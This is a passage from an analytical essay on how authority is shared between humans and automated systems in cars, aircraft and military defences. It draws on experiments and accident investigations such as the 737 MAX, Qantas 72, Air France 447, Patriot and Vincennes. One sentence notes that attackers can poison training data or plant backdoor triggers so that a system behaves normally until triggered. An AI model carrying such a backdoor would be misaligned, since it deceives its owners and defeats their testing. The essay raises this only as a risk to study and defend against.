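Inagaki and Sheridan point out that a computer could reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence before it warns the driver, but a later warning gives the driver less time to respond. Automatic braking can wait longer. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 72 km/h covers 30 metres in the second and a half that a driver might need to react, and a computer that brakes by itself can use that time to check that the obstacle is real. Warning and automatic braking therefore produce false alarms equally often only if both decide at the same moment on the same evidence.

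This suggests warning early and braking late, although early warnings also have drawbacks. Matsuoka tested ways of notifying drivers sooner and found an early signal that drivers accepted when the risk of collision was high or medium. When the risk was lower, none of the displays balanced safety and acceptance well.

Inagaki also reports a computer simulation of drivers whose attention had drifted while cruise control was working well. When the car ahead braked sharply, drivers had significantly more accidents with a system that only warned them (level 4) than with one that braked if they didn't respond within a set time (level 6) or one that braked as it sounded the alert (level 6.5). The result depends on how well the simulation represented inattention, but it agrees with the model.

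Finally, the model assumes that once automatic braking starts, it always prevents the accident. On a wet road or at high speed, the car may still hit the obstacle, but at a lower speed.

### Stopping a driver from changing lanes

A driver can also do something dangerous, rather than fail to do something necessary. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a driver who is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind in the next lane. Here A means the driver is starting a lane change. The computer makes its judgments in the opposite order, first inferring that the driver wants to change lanes, perhaps from frequent glances at the side mirror, and then checking whether the lane is clear.

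The car could sound a warning. It could also use soft protection by making the steering wheel stiffer, or hard protection by ignoring the driver's steering for a while. Hard protection works whenever the computer is right about both the driver and the traffic:

Prevention by hard protection = P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

For soft protection or a warning, this is multiplied by the chance that the driver breaks off the manoeuvre. Hard protection therefore prevents the most accidents in theory. All three designs wrongly oppose a safe lane change equally often, with probability P("A"|A) × P("U"|S). The driver can ignore a false warning or push through soft protection, but can't override hard protection.

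Inagaki and Sheridan think it may be hard to make such errors rare. Engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers, and no single threshold suits every driver, because a gap that seems safe to one may alarm another.

The computer might also intervene when the driver had no intention of changing lanes. If the lane is clear, this happens only when the computer is wrong about both the driver's intention and the traffic, and Inagaki and Sheridan consider the chance negligible if the errors are independent. If the computer misjudged intention 10% of the time and traffic 1% of the time, independent errors would coincide 0.1% of the time. But if darkness affected both the camera watching the driver's eyes and the one watching the road behind, the errors could coincide up to 1% of the time. Drivers might not notice these interventions, since they feel the protection only if they turn the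 wheel, but a car that also sounded an alert would annoy them.

Wrongly preventing a lane change usually delays the driver by a few seconds, but it can be far more serious if changing lanes is the only way to escape a hazard. Inagaki accepts that hard protection would work well if the machine's judgment were guaranteed never to be wrong, but gives the counterexample of a full petrol tanker that suddenly brakes just ahead, too close for the driver to stop. The driver might reasonably prefer to risk hitting a car in the next lane.

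*Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions* (Alzamili, 2020) tested something close to this in a driving simulator. Half of the 48 drivers had soft protection and half had hard protection. Each driver faced two dangers that the system could handle and two that it could not. In one of the two it could not handle, the system stopped the driver from steering into a motorcycle in the blind spot, and then the car ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone was almost never enough to avoid hitting that car. The table shows how many of the 48 encounters in each condition ended in a crash.

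| Danger | Type of crash | Soft protection | Hard protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the system's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 6 | 0 |
| Within the system's limits | With the car ahead | 1 | 3 |
| Outside the system's limits | With a vehicle in the next lane | 23 | 20 |
| Outside the system's limits | With the car ahead | 9 | 20 |

Hard protection did better at the task it was designed for, but when the danger was outside the system's limits, it led to more than twice as many crashes with the car ahead. Drivers with hard protection also took longer to brake, perhaps because a steering wheel that no longer matched the car's direction distracted them. Alzamili chose dangers the system could not detect, so the figures don't show which design would be safer in ordinary traffic. That depends on how often such dangers occur.

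### Which interventions drivers accept

*Support by Warning or by Action* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2007) compared warnings, automatic action and no help in a moving driving simulator. Both kinds of help prevented accidents, but how well drivers accepted them depended on the situation. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) gives detailed figures for an experiment with the same three conditions.

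Ten students drove at about 80 km/h on a simulated two-lane motorway while answering a simple sum every three seconds, which was meant to make them less aware of the traffic. Sometimes roadworks closed their lane, and they had to move over while a faster car was in their blind spot. At other times roadworks closed the other lane, and a fast car cut in ahead of them and braked hard. Each driver met each danger twice with each kind of help, so there were 20 encounters for each combination of danger and help.

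| Danger | No help | Warning | Automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes towards a car in the blind spot | 13 collisions | 1 collision | 3 collisions, with hard protection |
| A car cutting in and braking | 7 collisions | 2 collisions | 0 collisions, with automatic braking |

Automatic braking did slightly better than a warning, and hard protection did slightly worse, but the experiment was too small to show that either difference was real. All the drivers drove without help first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

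The drivers rated automatic braking and a warning equally acceptable. In the lane-change case, they rated hard protection about as effective as a warning but significantly less acceptable. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but may resist one that stops them from doing what they want.

Another plausible explanation is that the drivers did not understand why the steering had stopped responding to them, because the car in their blind spot was harder to see than the car that cut in and braked. Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation*, report that drivers did not always appreciate safety interventions whose purpose they did not understand, even when these greatly reduced accidents. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai likewise found that drivers accepted automatic intervention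 as long as it could not surprise them. In later work on blind-spot collisions, drivers accepted hard protection as readily as soft protection, so their resistance is not inevitable.

Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, compared soft protection with a warning in another simulator experiment. Both helped, but warnings sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and soft protection could fail when a driver was unsure what was happening and drew the wrong conclusion. A driver who feels the wheel stiffen and can't see any danger may decide the system is mistaken and push harder.

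Inagaki (2008), in *Smart Collaboration Between Humans and Machines Based on Mutual Understanding*, sees no serious concerns about giving a machine authority to act when a human cannot, but calls giving it authority to stop a human from acting controversial. This view matches the drivers' opinions but understates the danger of false alarms. A driver who accepts automatic braking in a simulator where the computer never makes a mistake might not accept it in a car that brakes for a shadow.

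### Stopping a take-off

After an engine failure during take-off, the crew may fail to stop before V1, the decision speed, or try to stop after it. Inagaki compares how a pilot and an automated system respond to an engine-failure alert.

The alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it or hesitate. A pilot who remains unsure can either trust the alert and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working. Inagaki considers the losses from three mistakes: taking off when the crew should have stopped, which forces them to dump fuel and make an emergency landing; stopping unnecessarily; and trying to stop too late and running off the end of the runway. The better decision-maker is the one with the lower expected loss, meaning the loss from each outcome weighted by its probability.

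| When the alert comes | Who can begin stopping before V1 | Better decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Pilot or computer | Pilot |
| Below V1 but near it | Computer, or a pilot who does not hesitate | Depends on the circumstances |
| Almost at V1 | Computer only | Depends on the circumstances |
| Even closer to V1 | Neither | Computer |

Far below V1, the pilot has time to notice that an engine-failure alert is false and enough runway to survive a delay or a mistake. Above V1, it is too late to stop safely, so the aircraft should continue whether or not the engine has failed. A computer can follow that rule every time, but a pilot who believes the alert may still try to stop.

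In between, no general ranking is possible. The better option presumably depends on how often alerts are false, how often pilots hesitate and how much worse an overrun is than an unnecessary stop. Inagaki also found that, in all four cases, a pilot who is unsure does at least as well by distrusting the alert as by trusting it. The reason is clearest near V1, where an airliner can climb away with one engine failed but may not have enough runway left to stop.

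Inagaki concludes that the decision should be neither fully automated nor always left to a human, which is the basis of situation-adaptive autonomy. But by the same analysis, the pilot could stay in charge if the display showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of only reporting an engine failure, because the pilot's expected loss in the last case would then equal the computer's.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray tested this in a twin-engine aircraft simulator in 1999. The clearer messages helped pilots decide correctly but did not ensure that they acted in time, and there were still some overruns when humans had full authority. There were no overruns when the computer could take over and continue the take-off once it calculated that the pilot could no longer begin stopping before V1.

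Many airlines have a simpler way to prevent late attempts to stop a takeoff. The captain takes his or her hand off the thrust levers at V1, which makes it slightly harder to stop on impulse when stopping is most likely to be a mistake. The crew still have the authority to stop.

### Automatic emergency braking on real roads

Crash records from cars now provide far more evidence than simulators can. In a 2017 study, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Cars that only warned of a collision ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than similar cars with neither feature, and cars that also braked automatically did so 50% less often.

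A partnership between carmakers and the US government found a larger difference in 2022. Warnings alone reduced such crashes by 16%, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 49%. Its 2025 update found that automatic braking had improved, reducing these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. Buyers who choose safety equipment may drive more carefully, which could exaggerate the benefit of either system, but this does not easily explain why warnings with braking prevent so many more crashes than warnings alone.

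Inagaki recounted in 2011 that Japanese regulators feared drivers would stop paying attention if their cars did all the emergency braking. Carmakers there therefore offered it as a way to make collisions less severe, not to avoid them. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on it so heavily, because they would rarely see it work and could gain nothing useful from the few seconds in which it acted. Some drivers may have become less careful anyway, but crashes still fell by about half, and that figure already includes the effects of any such carelessness.

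In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by 27% overall but made no measurable difference on dark roads without street lights, though newer sensors may do better. The model's P("U"|U) is an average, and the detection rate may be lowest where the driver most needs help, such as on the dark road.

False braking also happens. In 2021, Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, expanded an investigation of Honda's automatic braking system to about three million cars, after drivers complained that their cars had braked with nothing in the way. Some complaints involved crashes and injuries. Honda suggested that some drivers might not have understood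 the system's limits.

Complaints don't show how often false braking occurs, because most drivers who experience it probably never report it. A rough calculation can still show how rarely it would have to cause a crash for automatic braking to be worthwhile. The United States has about two million police-reported rear-end crashes a year and 280 million vehicles, or one crash per 140 vehicle-years. If automatic braking prevents a third of these crashes that a warning would not, it prevents one additional crash per 420 vehicle-years. If each vehicle also braked falsely once in ten years, there would be 42 false brakings for each additional crash prevented. The system would then be worthwhile if fewer than one in 42 false brakings caused a comparable crash and the rest did little harm.

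Governments have mostly accepted the case for automatic braking. The EU has required it on all new cars since July 2024. In April 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring it on nearly all new cars and light trucks in the United States by September 2029. The systems must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

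The rule includes two tests for false braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. Two tests can't represent everything that might confuse a sensor. The main carmakers' trade group objected that avoiding every collision at such speeds would require cars to brake much earlier than drivers expect, which might cause other cars to run into them. In January 2025, the group asked a federal court to overturn the rule, and its deadline and standard may be changed or dropped.

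A rule can require a car to brake automatically and still give the driver the last word. The UN regulation that Europe uses requires that the driver be able to interrupt emergency braking, for example by pressing the accelerator hard. This lets an attentive driver override a false alarm. However, a panicking driver may press the accelerator by mistake, and the car may treat that as a deliberate override.

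## Who judges how abnormal the situation is, and what happens when the judgment is wrong

When a car's software judges whether a hard press on the accelerator is deliberate or panicked, it also determines whether the driver or the car has authority over the brakes. Every graded scheme has this problem. People might agree that the crew should decide in routine conditions and the machine in critical ones, but whoever judges whether conditions are critical also determines who is in charge.

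A graded scheme therefore replaces the question of who should have authority with the question of how abnormal the situation is. This helps if the second question is easier to answer correctly, as it usually is when an aircraft is about to hit a mountain. It helps much less if the evidence is ambiguous or false.

### Machine, operator or commander

A machine can classify a situation faster than a person can, and it may be the only one able to if the operator is unconscious. But it relies on its own sensors, so a faulty sensor can give it authority when it is least fit to act.

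An operator may have evidence that the machine lacks, such as a radio call or the view from a window. But an operator who can reclassify the situation at will has the last word in every class, because they can declare the situation routine whenever they disagree with the machine. Operators can also misjudge their own condition. For example, pilots who are short of oxygen often feel well.

A commander can classify the situation in advance, as a captain does by activating an Aegis doctrine statement. The commander may know from intelligence reports that an attack is likely, but the classification may stay in force after the threat has gone.

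In most designs, people set the limits, the machine applies them, and the operator can object. Designers then need a rule for disagreements, and one option is to let each party change the situation's class in only one direction. Reactor protection works roughly like this, since either the operators or the automatic system can start a shutdown but neither can stop one. This works well only if one of the classes is safe.

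### One faulty sensor on the 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than its predecessor had and mounted them higher and farther forward. In some manoeuvres, such as those close to a stall, this made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. Boeing corrected this with software called MCAS (FAA, 2020), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted only if the pilot was flying by hand, the flaps were up, and the angle of attack (the angle at which the air met the wings) was above a threshold.

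In effect, MCAS classified each situation as either normal or dangerously nose-high, using only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high, because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. Once the flaps were up, the following cycle began:

1. MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
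2. The captain moved it back with a switch on the control wheel, which overrode MCAS.
3. When he released the switch, MCAS reset itself. Five seconds later it could act again, and the sensor was still giving the same false reading.

MCAS pushed the nose down 21 times in just over five minutes, and the crew countered it each time with the trim switch. The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The first officer used the switch more briefly, so the stabiliser moved further towards nose-down. Eventually he was pulling on the column with 93 pounds of force, but the aircraft was still diving. It hit the sea about a minute after he took control, killing all 189 people on board.

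The captain could override each command, but this did not correct the classification that produced it. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before, and had stopped MCAS for the rest of the flight by switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. But their written report did not mention this, and neither the flight manual nor pilot training described MCAS. The second crew also had to deal with several other warnings that the same sensor had set off.

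Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) notes that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. MCAS would not have acted without the false classification.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators blamed repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after a false sensor reading, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, the US accident investigation agency, disputes their account of why the sensor failed and thinks a bird probably knocked off its vane. It also points out that Boeing had sent airlines information about MCAS four months before the crash.

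The Ethiopian crew did switch off the stabiliser motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. After they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. An operator who corrects the machine's classification may be too late to undo what the machine has done.

### Three sensors on Qantas flight 72

More sensors do not guarantee a correct classification. The Qantas A330 that plunged off Western Australia in 2008 had three data units, and its flight-control computers compared their angle-of-attack readings. One faulty unit should not have been able to mislead them. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of Australia's transport accident investigators, explains how it did:

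1. The computers normally used the average of the readings from units 1 and 2.
2. If one of those readings differed sharply from the other two, the computers used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds instead.
3. After 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next readings as valid.

A single false spike therefore did no harm, but the computers could accept a second spike 1.2 seconds after the first. On flight 72, the second spike was 50.6 degrees. The computers averaged it with the normal reading from unit 2, got about 26 degrees, and pushed the nose down as if the aircraft were close to a stall. The captain's stick had no effect for about two seconds, and the aircraft descended 690 feet before returning to its original height.

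The false data did so much damage partly because it was plausible enough for the computers to act on. If the average had exceeded 30 degrees, the computers would have switched to a mode in which one of the two protections that pushed the nose down was inactive, so a larger error might have done less harm.

People can correct a machine's classification quickly if they know which evidence to reject. The crew had two minutes between the first fault and the first plunge. They could have prevented the plunge only by switching off the air-data part of unit 1, but they received no message to do so, and the ATSB did not think a crew could reasonably be expected to work this out. By the time another Qantas A330 developed the same fault that December, Airbus had issued a new procedure, and that crew switched off the faulty part after 28 seconds.

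This was the only known accident of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate that certification rules allowed for a failure of this severity. The ATSB concluded that Airbus's engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically checking how the software handled every type of input, especially as it switched modes. Such checking is feasible for one small part of a system but much harder for a whole system.

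### Air France 447 and the return of control

On the 737 MAX and the Qantas A330, machines took authority they should not have had. On Air France flight 447, the machine gave authority back when the crew were not ready for it. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, reconstructed the last minutes of the flight, which was crossing the Atlantic at night on 1 June 2009:

- **2:10:05.** Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings no longer agreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the automatic control of engine thrust followed. The flight-control computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling.
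- **The next 46 seconds.** The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed and lost speed.
- **2:10:51.** The stall warning began to sound continuously. Neither pilot mentioned it.
- **About 2:11:45.** The captain had just returned from his rest break. The measured speeds had fallen so low that the computers treated them as invalid, and the stall warning stopped, although the aircraft was now deeply stalled.
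- **After 2:12.** The pilot pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do. The speeds became valid again, and so the warning came back.
- **2:14:28.** The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

The computers correctly detected that their airspeed readings were unreliable, but they displayed consequences such as the loss of the autopilot without a message identifying the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which the BEA thinks may have led the crew to worry about flying too fast. Both pilots soon remarked that something was wrong with the speeds, but they did not connect this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

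The BEA considered their surprise normal for any crew, but nobody knows for certain why the pilot kept pulling the nose up. All three displayed speeds agreed again about a minute after the autopilot disconnected, but by then the stall warning was sounding. If the automation had been able to hold the aircraft's attitude and thrust for that minute, the crew might not have had an emergency to handle.

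Designers can easily make one of these errors less likely by making the other more likely. A machine that gives up control whenever its sensors disagree slightly will surprise its crew more often, while one that keeps control despite large disagreements will act on false data more often. Reducing both requires better evidence or a better way of transferring control.

### An enemy can choose the class

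Unlike natural hazards such as ice and birds, an enemy might know a system's thresholds and exploit them. The enemy could fake the signs of an emergency to make a machine fire, or stay just below the threshold so that the decision remains with a slower human.

In June 2021, faked tracking signals showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching to within about two miles of Sevastopol, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Webcams showed both ships still in port in Odesa. A defence system that classified threats from these signals alone would have reported two NATO warships approaching, an error that anyone who checked the webcams could have caught.

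Hiding from a machine can be just as simple. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a test of a robot that engineers had trained to detect people. For six days, the engineers refined the software while US Marines walked around in front of the robot. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to touch it without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. All eight succeeded without knowing anything about the robot's software. This was one early system, and later ones may be harder to fool.

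An enemy could also interfere earlier. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that attackers can corrupt training data or plant a backdoor, so that a system behaves normally until it encounters a trigger. Ordinary tests would then give the system's owners false confidence in its classifications.

A loss of communications is ambiguous too. A headquarters may be silent because it has been destroyed, its radio has broken down, or an enemy is jamming it. The Soviet Perimeter system did not treat silence alone as proof of an attack. The original 2012 version of the US directive on autonomous weapons was more cautious. It said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle was not to choose new targets for itself if it lost contact with its operator. An enemy therefore can't give the weapon more authority by jamming it, but can still make it less useful.

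### When two automated sides react to each other

A dangerous classification can also arise without faults or deception. Suppose two rival warships use the same graded scheme. Each moves to caution when another ship points a targeting radar at it, and then aims its weapons, which requires switching on its own targeting radar. If one ship's targeting radar accidentally sweeps across the other, the second ship aims at the first, and the first aims back. If the scheme treats mutual aiming as critical, each machine may within seconds gain authority to fire, even though both ships applied their rules correctly and neither crew wanted a fight.

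Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, ran a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia and described it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In the game, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and players changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve. In a real crisis, a commander might likewise give a machine more authority in order to impress an opponent, regardless of the actual threat. A wargame can show how such escalation might happen, but not how likely it is.

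Machines reacted to one another in US financial markets on 6 May 2010, when share prices fell sharply and mostly recovered within about half an hour. At the worst point, high-frequency trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, largely among themselves, while adding only about 200 to their total holdings. An automatic rule then paused trading in those contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised and began to recover when trading resumed.

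Scharre uses this crash to explain the danger of a "flash war". An exchange can impose a pause on all its traders, but no authority can impose one on warring states. A navy could build a pause into its own ships, for example by requiring a human to authorise further shots after the first automatic engagement. The pause would give the crew a chance to notice a mistake, but it might be fatal if several missiles arrived together. Before a crisis, rival navies could also agree on pauses or minimum distances, though each would have to trust the other to comply.

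### Better sensors, thresholds and defaults

Boeing's changes to MCAS apply several remedies at once. According to the FAA, the new software works as follows:

- It compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and tells the crew.
- It takes the middle of three numbers, namely the two current readings and the value it used last. A brief jump in one sensor therefore has little effect.
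- It acts only if the angle of attack rises from low to high after the flaps are up. On the Lion Air flight, the false reading was already high.
- It acts once each time the angle becomes high, and resets only when the angle has fallen well below the threshold. The pilots' trim switch no longer resets it.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone.

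The last change may be the most widely useful because it works even when the machine misjudges the situation. If the machine wrongly concludes that the aircraft is about to stall, the crew can still fly it. But designers cannot limit every action in this way, because some actions, such as firing a missile, cannot be done partially.

Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which of them is right. With three, a computer can trust the majority, provided that the sensors fail independently. Suppose each has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight. If p is that chance, the probability that at least two of the three are wrong is:

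3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3 in a million

Suppose there is also a one in 10,000 chance that ice blocks all three sensors at once. That is 100 in a million, more than 30 times the risk from independent failures, and adding more sensors of the same type would barely reduce it. Air France 447 probably had this kind of shared failure. A different type of sensor would help more. Boeing's 787 can estimate its airspeed partly from the angle of attack if its airspeed readings are unreliable. But angle-of-attack data can also be false, as it was on Qantas 72.

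Separate thresholds for entering and leaving a class stop authority from switching back and forth, but if a sensor is stuck at a false value, the machine might never leave the critical class. MCAS now avoids this by acting only once, which is enough for its purpose. A system that must keep acting, such as a ship's defences during a long attack, cannot use the same limit.

Designers also need a default for when the class of situation is uncertain. For MCAS, switching it off is a good default because airliners rarely fly in the conditions it was built for. The stall warning on flight 447 went silent when speed data was missing. Keeping it on until valid data showed that the stall was over would have been safer, although a false warning might then have lasted longer.

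### Handing over control and recording the change

A gradual handover gives the human time to understand the situation before taking control. UN rules for cars that keep themselves in lane require the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to slow to a stop.

Some drivers will need more than ten seconds to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator, with no emergency and no deadline, and they took between about 2 and 26 seconds. Even a driver who is holding the wheel may not yet understand the traffic. A longer handover is better if the machine can keep driving safely in the meantime, but it may be handing over because it can't drive safely.

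The machine should also show why it is handing over control. On flight 447, the pilots saw a list of systems that had stopped working. A message that the airspeed readings disagreed, along with the pitch and thrust to hold, would probably have been more useful. Designers can provide such a message only for types of failure they have foreseen. For other failures, the machine may be able to report only which of its measurements conflict.

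A record of each change of authority can help the next crew. If the Lion Air aircraft had automatically reported that MCAS acted repeatedly until the pilots switched off the motor it controlled, mechanics might have grounded the plane, or the next crew might have known what to do. The UN rules require automated cars to record when the system switches on or off, when it prompts the driver to take over, and when the driver overrides it.

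Records do not always reveal a problem in time. The data unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier. That failure produced confusing messages, but the aircraft did not plunge. The crew switched the unit off, and mechanics tested it and found nothing wrong. The ATSB recommended better records of such faults, but concluded that better records would not have prevented the accident, because one earlier fault was not a good enough reason to investigate further.

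### Whether learned systems recognise the unfamiliar

A system that learns from data may have no simple measurement, such as a difference between two sensors' readings, to show that conditions are abnormal. Researchers therefore build detectors that score how unfamiliar an input is and raise an alarm if the score passes a threshold. In a graded scheme, the alarm could transfer authority to a human.

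Yucen Lily Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that many of these detectors do not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Some look for inputs the system is uncertain about, but a program trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat and be uncertain about a blurred photograph of an ordinary dog. Others look for inputs that differ from the training data in the features the system has learned to use, but those features may not capture what makes a new input unfamiliar. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more training data did not remove the problem.

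Language models have a related weakness. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 of them in *AbstentionBench* (2025) on questions that a model should decline to answer, such as those that rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining, by 24% on average, though carefully written instructions helped. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the figure may be out of date, but the result shows that a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at recognising those it cannot solve.

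Results for robots doing specific tasks are more encouraging. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), Chen Xu and colleagues describe a detector that learns only from successful attempts and raises an alarm when a new attempt looks too different from them. They set the alarm threshold with a method called conformal prediction. In the simplest version of this method, an engineer records the highest unfamiliarity score from each of 99 successful attempts and uses the 95th lowest as the threshold. A new successful attempt then has at most a 5% chance of causing a false alarm.

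That guarantee holds only if new attempts resemble the recorded ones, and it limits false alarms but not missed failures. The detector may raise alarms all day if the lighting in a factory changes, and it may miss a failure that looks like success.

In March 2026 Sharma and Pursiainen argued more broadly that better technology will not eliminate surprise in systems as interconnected as power grids. They warn that a machine facing truly new conditions may do nothing, behave erratically or repeat an earlier response. They are probably right that some surprises will always remain, but people also fail to recognise new situations, as the crew of flight 447 did. A graded scheme only requires the machine to detect that a situation is beyond its abilities, which may be much easier than working out what to do.

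A machine that detects an abnormal situation must then have a person available to help. Waymo found during the San Francisco power cut that a detector can work well for each car and still fail for the fleet, because the same event may be unfamiliar to every car at once.

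## Whether a human with the last word improves decisions

Giving a person the last word helps only if they correct more mistakes than they add. Most rules that keep a human in charge assume that they will, or that someone will at least be responsible if things go wrong. Two military accidents and a long series of experiments give reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its computers classify each object the radar detects and either recommend firing or, in automatic mode, fire unless the operators stop them. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) say that an operator who switches to automatic mode against a ballistic missile is trading control to the computer.

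During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003 the system classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and both crew members died. On 2 April it classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

The Tornado should have identified itself by answering an electronic query. FlightGlobal (2004), citing a British Ministry of Defence report, attributes the missing reply to a suspected power failure that the crew could not see. The battery was also working without its usual links to headquarters, and its operators had seconds to decide whether to fire at what seemed to be a missile heading for their radar.

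In the second case, according to Scharre's *Army of None*, headquarters told the crew to make their launchers ready, but nobody ordered them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

In both cases people could have prevented the launch. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, Hawley (2007) traces their failure to do so to decisions made years earlier. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training had not covered this. Crews practised fixed drills and learned to react quickly and trust the system, and the Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley calls the result automation bias, but warns against blaming the operators too much, because they did what the Army had trained them to do.

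US Patriot units fired at 11 objects during the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, compares this with the 41,000 flights that coalition aircraft made within a large network of Patriot batteries. Two mistakes in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000. The system could therefore be right about almost every aircraft and still be wrong in nearly a fifth of its firings. An operator who knew only the one-in-20,000 figure would have had little reason to question a missile warning.

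The board recommended giving operators more control, and Hawley wanted soldiers to be the "ultimate decision makers". But the crews already had the authority to hold fire. They lacked evidence that the classification was wrong and practice at questioning it, which is why the board also wanted training to include unexpected, confusing situations. More human control might also have weakened the defence against real missiles. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage.

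### USS *Vincennes* in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used recordings from the ship's Aegis system to work out what its crew could have seen. The airliner was climbing steadily in a civilian air corridor and transmitting the code that the airport had assigned to it. The crew came to believe that it was an F-14 fighter diving towards them:

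1. Soon after take-off, an operator picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. It may have come from an aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still querying the area around the airport and did not follow the airliner automatically.
2. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else questioned the label.
3. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was about 12 to 15 nautical miles away, another operator began to report that it was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing.
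4. The officer advising the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the display in front of him.
5. The captain, who had been concentrating on the gunboats, had less than a minute left to decide. He fired.

Medical experts who advised the investigators suggested that the operator had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect a certain event misperceive evidence that doesn't fit it. The display design was also a problem, since the large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude.

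The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the altitude mistake mattered. General George Crist thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because an unidentified aircraft at that height could still have attacked. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby frigate, later wrote that he had judged the aircraft not to be a threat.

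The Patriot operators trusted a machine that was wrong, while the *Vincennes* crew misread correct data from theirs. At first glance, the two accidents seem to call for opposite remedies, with more human authority over Patriot and less on the *Vincennes*.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) encourage this reading in *What is Human in Judgment?* by writing that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The investigation contradicts this claim. Aegis measured the aircraft's height and speed accurately, but Crowe stressed that it could not identify aircraft types, which he said was a matter for human judgment.

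Giving Aegis the last word might therefore not have saved the airliner. The outcome would have depended on which rule someone had entered beforehand. The captain had told his superiors that he would fire at 20 nautical miles if the aircraft did not turn away, and then chose to wait. A machine following that rule would have fired sooner than he did, but one that could fire only at descending aircraft would not have fired.

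Researchers can test whether human authority helps on average by running experiments that compare people using a machine, people working without one, and the machine alone. Studying accidents can't answer this question, because an operator who correctly cancels a launch seldom prompts a public inquiry.

### Experiments before 2025

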